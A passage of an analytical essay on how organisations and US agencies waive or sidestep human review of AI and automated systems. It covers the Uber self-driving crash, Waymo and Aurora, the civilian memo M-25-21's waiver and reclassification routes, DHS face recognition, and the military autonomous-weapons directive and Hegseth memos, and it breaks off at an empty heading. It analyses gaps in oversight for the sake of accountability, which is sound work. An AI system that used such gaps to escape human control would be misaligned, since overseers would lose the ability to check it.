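The car's other safeguards did not make up for the operator's inattention. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Once it determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. That system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

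The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a layer of protection. A second operator, whose main job was to log events, might not have prevented the crash. But someone in the next seat might have seen the woman, and would have made it harder for the remaining operator to watch television.

The crash supports both sides of the argument about human review. The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer, which is a reason not to count a lone, bored operator as a strong safeguard. But Uber rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed its operators, so it removed one of its two operators without knowing how well the other was doing the job.

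When Uber resumed testing self-driving cars on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera that detected when the driver looked away. It also kept the factory braking system on.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, removed its operators more gradually. Its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews a system against set metrics before approving it, then monitors whether it still meets them. Critics can later check the decision against those metrics. Uber's test unit, by contrast, had no formal safety plan at the time of the Tempe crash.

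Waymo now runs a large driverless fleet, but a documented process has not prevented serious problems. California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several drove into active construction zones. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US and issued two recalls. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. It said this problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

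An earlier problem may be more worrying, because Waymo thought it had solved it. In December 2025, the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that might pass stopped school buses. It had already updated their software, but most of the incidents now under investigation happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The US road safety regulator is examining whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

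Waymo also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That could be true even though the cars handle certain situations badly. The overall record is relevant to whether driverless cars should be on the road at all, but it doesn't show that they are ready for every road. Waymo could respond to the freeway problem by withdrawing from freeways and still operate elsewhere.

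Aurora's first driverless trucks, launched in 2025, carried an observer in the back seat. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the trucks still used prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora said the request did not reflect a safety or technical problem, and that the observer did not interact with the truck in driverless mode. By that account, moving the observer made the trucks look more closely supervised but did not change who could prevent a crash.

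In July 2026 Aurora launched a new fleet of trucks from another manufacturer, International, with nobody in the front seats. Before the launch, Aurora completed its safety case, a structured body of evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the firm Edge Case reviewed it. By the end of June, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a human driver. That experience is useful but far too little to measure the rate of fatal crashes, because human drivers in the US average tens of millions of miles between such crashes.

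FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported that PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running their own trucks without an observer. In the same article, a Morgan Stanley analyst described the empty cab as the milestone investors had been waiting for. Pressure from investors is a reason to want someone outside the company to examine the evidence, though it does not make the trucks unsafe.

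### Conditions for less review

An organisation that wants to reduce review should first find out how many serious errors reviewers prevent, how many they introduce, and which other jobs they do. A finding that reviewers contribute little is good evidence for a waiver only if they had enough time, information and authority to do better. Otherwise, a manager could deny reviewers these resources and then cite their poor results as grounds for ending the review.

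The organisation also needs to test the system under the conditions in which it will run. A benefits office could have the software decide cases but not act on its decisions, while caseworkers decide the same cases independently. The test should include a busy month and any group of claimants for whom errors would be especially harmful. The office should then reduce review only for the kinds of case it has tested.

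A fallback has to work without the person the organisation is removing. If the software stops payments in error on a Friday night, someone must be able to find out, halt the run and get money to claimants before their rent is due. The office should rehearse this and time it. It should also check that its safeguards do not all depend on the same thing, since a monitoring tool that uses the software's records may fail when the software does.

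Finally, the organisation must be able to reverse the change. Automation can erode the skills of the people who used to do the work, and an office that dismisses its caseworkers may be unable to restore full review within a month, even if its waiver requires it. The office could keep some caseworkers in practice by having them review a sample of cases, and reduce the share of reviewed cases in stages. Reversing the policy does not help people it has already harmed. Where the harm would be hard to undo, the office should delay the decision's effect, for example by continuing a payment for two weeks after the software recommends stopping it.

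## How do US civilian agencies waive AI safeguards?

US civilian agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Agencies can waive the memo's safeguards, including human oversight, for high-impact AI. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo does not cover national security systems, and the military has its own approval rules.

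Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. They had until April 3, 2026 to document compliance. After that date, an agency with a non-compliant system had to stop using it, obtain a waiver, or show that the rules did not apply.

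### What a waiver requires

Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver. The officer consults other relevant officials, assesses the risks of the particular system in its setting, and states in writing that one of two grounds applies.

One ground for a waiver is that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, if a person had to approve every wildfire warning, the delay might cause deaths. The hypothetical benefits office could use this ground if a trial showed that its caseworkers introduced more serious errors than they fixed.

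The other ground is that meeting the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memo does not define "unacceptable" or "critical". Saving staff time probably would not qualify by itself, but an office whose reviews held up rent payments for weeks would have a better case. This ground also sets no limit on the added risk, so an officer could grant a waiver that leaves claimants less protected.

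After granting a waiver, the officer cannot delegate the responsibility, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if the system's conditions of use change significantly. The officer also keeps a central list of waivers and reports each one to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence. As far as law and policy allow, the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, or state that it has no waivers.

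These rules cover much, but not all, of what a good waiver record needs. The officer does not need OMB's approval, so OMB may learn of a waiver after the system is already running without the safeguard. The rules do not require a compensating control. The officer must also promote AI within the agency, which could make it harder to refuse a waiver for a popular project.

An agency may be able to cut human review without a waiver. M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it does not specify how many decisions a person must check. The benefits office could argue that its 5% sample is suitable, in which case its Chief AI Officer would not need to waive the requirement.

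### Who accepts the risk when there is no waiver

A system that follows all seven practices still carries residual risk, and the person who accepts that risk must sign the impact assessment. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system must first examine the assessment, and the signer must receive any comments.

The official who accepts the risk can be much more junior than the Chief AI Officer, because agencies must let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". The military's system safety standard, by contrast, requires a more senior signature for a higher risk. M-25-21 has no such scale. It mainly distinguishes between agencies that follow the minimum practices and those that don't, which is an imperfect guide to danger. A face-recognition system that meets every requirement could easily do more harm than a document search tool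 with a waiver.

The public may also learn less about ordinary risk acceptance than about waivers, because agencies do not have to publish the signature or the impact assessment.

### Ways to avoid needing a waiver

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The two grounds for a waiver have the same wording in both memos, and both memos require a report to OMB within 30 days, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the newer waiver standard as broader and more permissive. The memos differ more in how an agency can avoid needing a waiver.

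One of these is reclassification. Both memos list uses that normally need extra safeguards, such as deciding whether someone still qualifies for benefits, matching faces in police work or screening job applicants. An agency can find that a particular system on the list does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make this finding, based on a documented risk assessment. The officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the finding and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overturn it at any time, and OMB receives it only on request.

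M-25-21 also adds an exemption for any pilot "of limited scale and duration", but doesn't specify a number of users or months. The 2024 memo excluded AI that an agency used only for controlled testing or to decide whether to buy it, and it let agencies request a single extension of up to a year.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency must do | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk acceptance | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Follow all seven practices and sign the impact assessment | Neither the signature nor the assessment |
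| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer | Justify it in writing, certify it yearly and report it to OMB within 30 days | A summary with the justification |
| Finding that a use is not high-impact | An appropriate official | Document it for the Chief AI Officer and give it to OMB on request | A summary with the justification |
| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | Certify it, let people opt out when possible and follow the practices where practicable | No separate summary |

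Finding that a system is not high-impact takes less work than issuing a waiver, and it removes all seven requirements at once. An official who is unsure how to classify a system therefore has a reason to choose the lower category. In principle, the public summary should make a weak finding easy to spot.

Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses at least once a year, and these are the main public source on all four routes. The combined 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

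### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop examined about 20 agency compliance plans from 2025 in *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. Most plans described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed an approved waiver. Four agencies said they had found no AI use that needed one.

FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 2026 deadline. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described only one waiver. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review for a tool at the department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searched documents for lessons from past work, and had reported the waiver to OMB.

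The waiver is odd because the department labelled the tool not high-impact, so the tool did not need the review. The department may have granted the waiver before it settled on that label, or it may have chosen to apply the rules to a low-risk tool. Either way, the only documented example offers little evidence of how agencies would justify a waiver for a riskier system.

Agencies that comply do not need waivers, and some appear to have complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four others from use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. These are the agencies' own accounts, which can overstate compliance. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that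 the independent review and the monitoring rules were unfinished.

Other agencies removed systems from the high-impact category. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. The original labels may have been wrong, since an office assistant or a filing system may never be a principal basis for a decision about anyone. The changes do not show that either agency was evading the rules, but both appeared around the deadline, so it is reasonable to ask why they were made. The Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

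The Department of Health and Human Services is harder to judge. It listed only two high-impact uses among nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The category made up 23% of the Department of Homeland Security's inventory and 59% of the Department of Veterans Affairs'. In 2024, the health department applied extra safeguards to a tool that handled reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which ones staff should deal with first. A similar tool in the 2025 inventory extracts information and checks that reports are complete, but its entry does not mention prioritizing them. The lower classification may be right if the department removed the ranking from the tool. If it removed the ranking only from the description, a system with no required safeguards could delay help for a child in danger.

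Another of the department's planned tools would give initial scores to essays from health scholarship applicants. The department did not list it as even presumptively high-impact, which is hard to understand because a low initial score could keep an applicant from getting a scholarship.

Missing records also help explain the lack of waivers. When FedScoop published its survey, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted updated inventories nor responded. The General Services Administration had posted an inventory without risk levels. Nobody outside these agencies could tell whether they had complied, granted waivers or continued to use non-compliant systems.

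The requirements also contain exceptions. For example, agencies only have to offer appeals "when appropriate", so an agency can omit them without a waiver. The Transportation Security Administration did this for a high-impact screening tool called Answer Engine, stating that an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

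### When is an AI output "a principal basis"?

Many of these classifications depend on whether human review keeps an AI output from being a principal basis for the decision. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of that category.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The office argued that this review gives the decision its own justification, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It also thought some agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed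 the clearer instructions but warned that an AI summary or recommendation could still heavily influence who gets a job.

The office's position is sensible if officials do all of this. But an official with 300 applications may read only the AI's summaries, which would not meet the office's test. Automation bias could also weaken the review. An agency that relies on human review to avoid the high-impact category should therefore have evidence that the review is more than nominal.

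In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues more broadly that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. One example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The Department of Homeland Security said the system was not high-impact because it only alerts agents to objects it has learned to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

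Froude is persuasive about the tower, since without the alert there might be no encounter. But Froude's general argument goes too far. If any influence on a person made an output a principal basis, almost every tool officials consult would be high-impact, and the category would be useless for directing attention to the riskiest systems. A more practical test is how often officials would have acted differently without the output. Agencies could estimate this by having some officials decide a sample of cases without the AI.

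An agency can also find that a system is not high-impact because people review its output, and that finding can remain in force after the review stops. Australia addresses this problem with its duty to recheck. M-24-10 required the Chief AI Officer to reassess such a finding after a significant change. M-25-21 lets the officer revisit it but does not require a reassessment at any set time or after any event. A US agency could therefore drop both the reviewers and the safeguards without anyone granting a waiver.

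### Mobile Fortify

Even an AI system that an agency classifies as high-impact can be hard to track. One example is Mobile Fortify, the Department of Homeland Security's face-recognition app, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using in May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app returns possible matches from government records. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

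In the January 2026 data, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed ICE's version of the app as deployed and high-impact, but ICE had not finished its testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring rules, fail-safe or appeal process. The entry for possible harms stated only that the impact assessment would identify them.

The unfinished safeguards are still needed even though an agent sees each match before acting on it. In the case Green described, London police believed far more face-recognition matches than they should have. Testing would show how often Mobile Fortify produces wrong matches, and an appeal process would let a wrongly identified person challenge the match.

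M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, and ICE had already used the app for eight months. ICE may have relied on the memo's one-year deadline for documenting the safeguards, which had not yet passed. By that deadline, April 3, ICE had to complete the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the app, unless the app qualified as a pilot.

When FedScoop surveyed agencies that month, the app was still in use and the department had not published an update. A partial government shutdown had affected the department for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

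FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that the July update described safeguards for high-impact systems, but the article did not mention Mobile Fortify. No public waiver for the app is known. ICE may have completed the safeguards in time, completed them late or granted a waiver without publishing it. A later inventory that lists the safeguards as finished would not show which happened unless it also gave the dates.

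### Changes in Homeland Security's inventory

In January, the department had listed 51 active high-impact uses. It had found that another 46 were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that normally are, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. For most of the 46, the department said the AI only supported a decision.

The July inventory moved a few more systems into this group. One is a database that immigration officers use to check visa applicants. The department explained that it was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Critics can examine that explanation, and may dispute it because the tool also uses face recognition to detect fraud. Another system lets travellers verify their identity on a phone. The department gave no reason for reclassifying it and deleted the safeguard information it had published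 before. The new classification may be correct, but M-25-21 requires a public justification, and without one an outsider cannot tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or trying to avoid the rules.

ICE also moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The inventory gave no reason for the change. ICE may have limited the tool to a small trial, which would make the pilot exemption appropriate. If it only changed the label, the tool would still need all seven practices.

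Other changes suggest that the rules had some effect. The department moved Answer Engine into the high-impact category. ICE retired an AI tool for screening job applicants' résumés and its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE did not have to give a reason, so it may have retired them because they worked badly rather than because of the rules.

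Assessments of the inventory differ partly because they measure different things. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January version contained the required information. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. Mobile Fortify's "in-progress" entries show that an inventory can have every field filled in without helping a reader judge the risk.

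### Homeland Security's broader waiver power

In September 2026, a revised Homeland Security directive expanded the power of the department's Chief AI Officer, who can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its bans on certain uses of AI. One ban prohibits staff from relying solely on AI to make an arrest, conduct a search or deny a government benefit. Another covers improper large-scale surveillance.

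The officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the new power should not let the officer bypass its two grounds for waivers or its reporting rules. However, the directive also covers national security systems. M-25-21 does not apply to those systems, so the department's own limits matter more there.

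Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) doubt that these conditions are enough. Bowman pointed out that the directive requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected any capable officer to find a way to explain away conflicts with other policies. A department may have good reasons to allow exceptions in an emergency, but these could still expire after a few weeks and be independently reviewed afterwards. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reported that the officer had used the power.

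The revision also makes classification more important because it requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. The previous version required oversight for AI that affected rights or safety, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. If an official finds that a system is not high-impact because a person reviews its output, the directive no longer requires the department to keep that review.

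## How are approvals for autonomous weapons and military AI waived?

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, but it allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive both approvals in cases of "urgent military need".

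### What "human judgment" means

Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when a weapon uses force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, this means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to review every target. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

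For example, a commander might study an area, judge it clear of civilians, and send a drone to destroy any missile launchers it finds there in the next hour. That could meet the standard even though nobody approves the individual strikes. US policy does not ban such weapons, so the military needs the senior approvals, but not a waiver, to use one without human review of each target.

The flexible wording is useful because a crew defending a ship against missiles may have only seconds to act. But it makes the standard hard to enforce, because it sets no minimum that an outsider could check.

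### Which weapons need senior approval

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before the military fields it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research and engineering.

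At the development stage, these officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for results from realistic tests, adequate training for operators, a way to monitor the weapon and a completed legal review.

Weapons in four categories do not need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected
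- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The exemptions work much like reclassification, though exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and procurement. The department's procurement guidance must require officials to document a finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require anyone to publish the finding.

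The boundary around semi-autonomous weapons leaves the most room for dispute. An operator must select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than just a model of tank. However, the software may find possible targets, show them to the operator and rank those the operator selects. If it proposed forty targets in a minute and the operator accepted each with a click, the military might still call the weapon semi-autonomous, even though the review was nominal. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a separate program that recommends targets to planners.

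The directive is stricter than M-25-21, the civilian memo, about changes after approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Someone must still decide whether an updated AI model has changed that much.

### What the waiver lifts

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. In principle, an official could use this to bypass colleagues who would have refused approval. The directive does not define "urgent military need", limit how long a waiver lasts or require a compensating control.

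It also does not list requirements that the Deputy Secretary cannot waive. The waiver is limited by its scope, which covers only the senior approvals and the section on how officials conduct them.

| Requirement | Can this waiver lift it? |
|---|---|
| Senior approval before development and before fielding | Yes |
| Senior officials' check that the weapon allows for human judgment | Yes |
| Senior officials' check that the legal review is complete | Yes |
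| Duty to design the weapon to allow for human judgment | No |
| Realistic testing | No |
| The legal review itself | No |
| Duty to follow the law of war | No |

A waiver leaves the human-judgment standard in force but removes the senior officials' check that the weapon meets it. The military service that wants the weapon must still design and test it properly and have lawyers review it. The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates some weapons independently, but otherwise the service would largely be judging its own work. If the service had tested a drone only in open desert and now wanted to use it in a city, a waiver might mean that nobody outside the service asks how the drone would distinguish a military truck from a delivery van.

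Some emergencies could justify that risk, but the most obvious one, defending a base from incoming missiles or drones, is already exempt from senior review if an operator supervises the weapon. The waiver is therefore likely to matter most for weapons that go out and attack targets, or that work without supervision. Mistakes by such weapons may be harder to stop.

### What Congress learns

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* created section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex.

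The required notice contains only part of what a good waiver record needs. The law does not require it to estimate the residual risk, report test results or describe any safeguard that replaces the review. The notice must give an expected duration, but not an expiry date. The committees may not hear about a waiver until the weapon has been in use for several weeks.

The public may not hear about a waiver, because the law does not require anyone to publish the notice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The department could therefore have used its waiver power even if no notices have been published.

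Congress could also learn of a waiver through the annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the department must send the committees through 2029. The 2026 act expanded that report to cover legal reviews. A member who saw a newly fielded weapon in the report could ask whether it went through senior review.

### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a much broader approach to risk in an AI strategy memo dated January 9, 2026. He ordered senior leaders of the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define that phrase, but in AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

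Hegseth's statement accepts risk for a whole department, whereas a waiver under Directive 3000.09 covers a particular system and requires the Deputy Secretary to decide that its circumstances are urgent. One project in the memo gives AI models to three million staff, while another develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in an attack. The consequences of delay and failure are very different in these two projects, so one judgment about speed is unlikely to be right for both. The memo also contains no estimate of the risk and no limit on how much is acceptable.

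A strategy memo does not have to contain a hazard analysis, and this one does not replace the analysis that weapons programmes carry out under MIL-STD-882E. But it could influence how officials interpret the results. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and told the department's digital and AI office to rank a wider set of projects by speed and impact. He also ordered measures of how much AI systems are used and how the systems affect missions, but none of errors or accidents, so a manager who delayed a project to fix a fault might look worse than one who missed the fault.

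The memo's most concrete change to waivers is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", those not set by an act of Congress, and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth's examples of obstacles include testing, certification and the authorization to operate that a computer system needs. The memo does not require the board to record the remaining risk, name a risk owner, set an expiry date or publish its decisions, though the board may do some of these things anyway.

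It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy rather than an act of Congress. If the board's power extends to all such policy, it could waive requirements that the Deputy Secretary's waiver does not cover, including testing and the human-judgment standard. A narrower reading seems more likely, because the directive has its own waiver procedure and gives the decision to a more senior official. Hegseth did not mention the directive or say he was changing that procedure.

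Section 130g requires the department to notify congressional committees of any waiver "under" Directive 3000.09. If the board waived a testing rule for an autonomous weapon, the department might argue that the board had acted under the January memo instead, so no notice was required. Congress could close this gap by requiring notice of any decision that lifts one of the directive's requirements, whoever makes it.

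### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race. Companies release better models every few months, and a military that takes years to approve one will be using outdated technology. He therefore wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also argues that quick trials with real users reveal problems sooner. That is often true of office software, where someone can correct a bad answer, but it is less true of weapons, because the first sign of a problem may be a strike on the wrong target.

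Speed could also save lives. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper which argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If a new system is safer than the one it replaces, delay keeps the less safe system in use longer. But the department needs test results to know that the new system is safer, and Hegseth listed testing among the possible obstacles.

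The argument for speed is probably strongest in drone defence. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

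This memo is in some ways more careful than the January strategy because it covers one type of system, links faster approval to test results and keeps the existing rules on using these systems. However, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. This means the person who wants to keep a safeguard has to justify the decision, whereas a waiver requires that of the person who removes one. The requirement should discourage officials from refusing out of habit, but it may also discourage someone who has a real concern and little time to write it up.

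### Did the January memo remove the human-judgment requirement?

In February 2026, the department rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, which barred their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The decision was consistent with the January memo, in which Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the decision a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

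But the text of the memo does not support the stronger claim that Hegseth removed the human-judgment requirement, since it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. Hegseth did tell the department's chief digital and AI officer to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which could lead to changes in the directive but does not itself amend it. In late March, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as US policy. The memo also has a classified annex, so its public text cannot fully settle whether Hegseth removed the requirement.

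Human Rights Watch's broader concern is harder to dismiss, because a safeguard can stay in the rules while few people have the time or training to apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 Government Accountability Office report that found some evidence of this. Auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about its 2021 responsible AI tenets. Most projects had taken at least the first steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

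The survey was small, and some projects were at an early stage. It did not find that anyone had waived a rule. The tenets are guidance, so a project team can depart from them without requesting a waiver or naming a risk owner.

### The revision of the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, orders the department to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and to review it every year. The memorandum does not specify what should happen to the human-judgment standard, the senior approvals or the waiver. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable. The revision could therefore loosen the approvals or leave them largely as they are.

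The same order contains a stricter waiver for contracts. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Each exception should include measures to reduce the risk, and the agency head must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no maximum length for a waiver that lets the military field an autonomous weapon without senior review. The revision would be a good opportunity to add a limit.

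Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce that danger if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) said he also asked about friendly fire, civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the department had briefed its allies.

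The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest one available to the public. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Washington Post story, reports that the new version was still not public at the end of September, after the deadline. The department may have finished it without releasing it. By law, it must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress could know more than the public.

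Adevărul also describes UN talks in September at which the US and Russia pushed to weaken a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. Negotiators removed a rule that a person must verify targets identified by AI before an attack. The US position may suggest what the government wants from its own policy, but it is also consistent with keeping the 2023 directive, which does not require a person to verify every target either.

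### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the department approved a revised doctrine on how the military chooses targets. It did not announce the change and has not released the document, although it is unclassified. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

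A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement and the new chapter could both be accurate, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter is about future ones.

The doctrine does not waive anything. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects and attacks targets while a person monitors it is still autonomous, and it needs both senior approvals unless it is exempt. If the military follows the doctrine, it will have more weapons to review. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the military is also creating a command to build uncrewed weapons quickly, and that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Unless the department expands its senior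 review capacity, officials may face pressure to grant more waivers or interpret the exemptions more broadly.

### The Senate proposals

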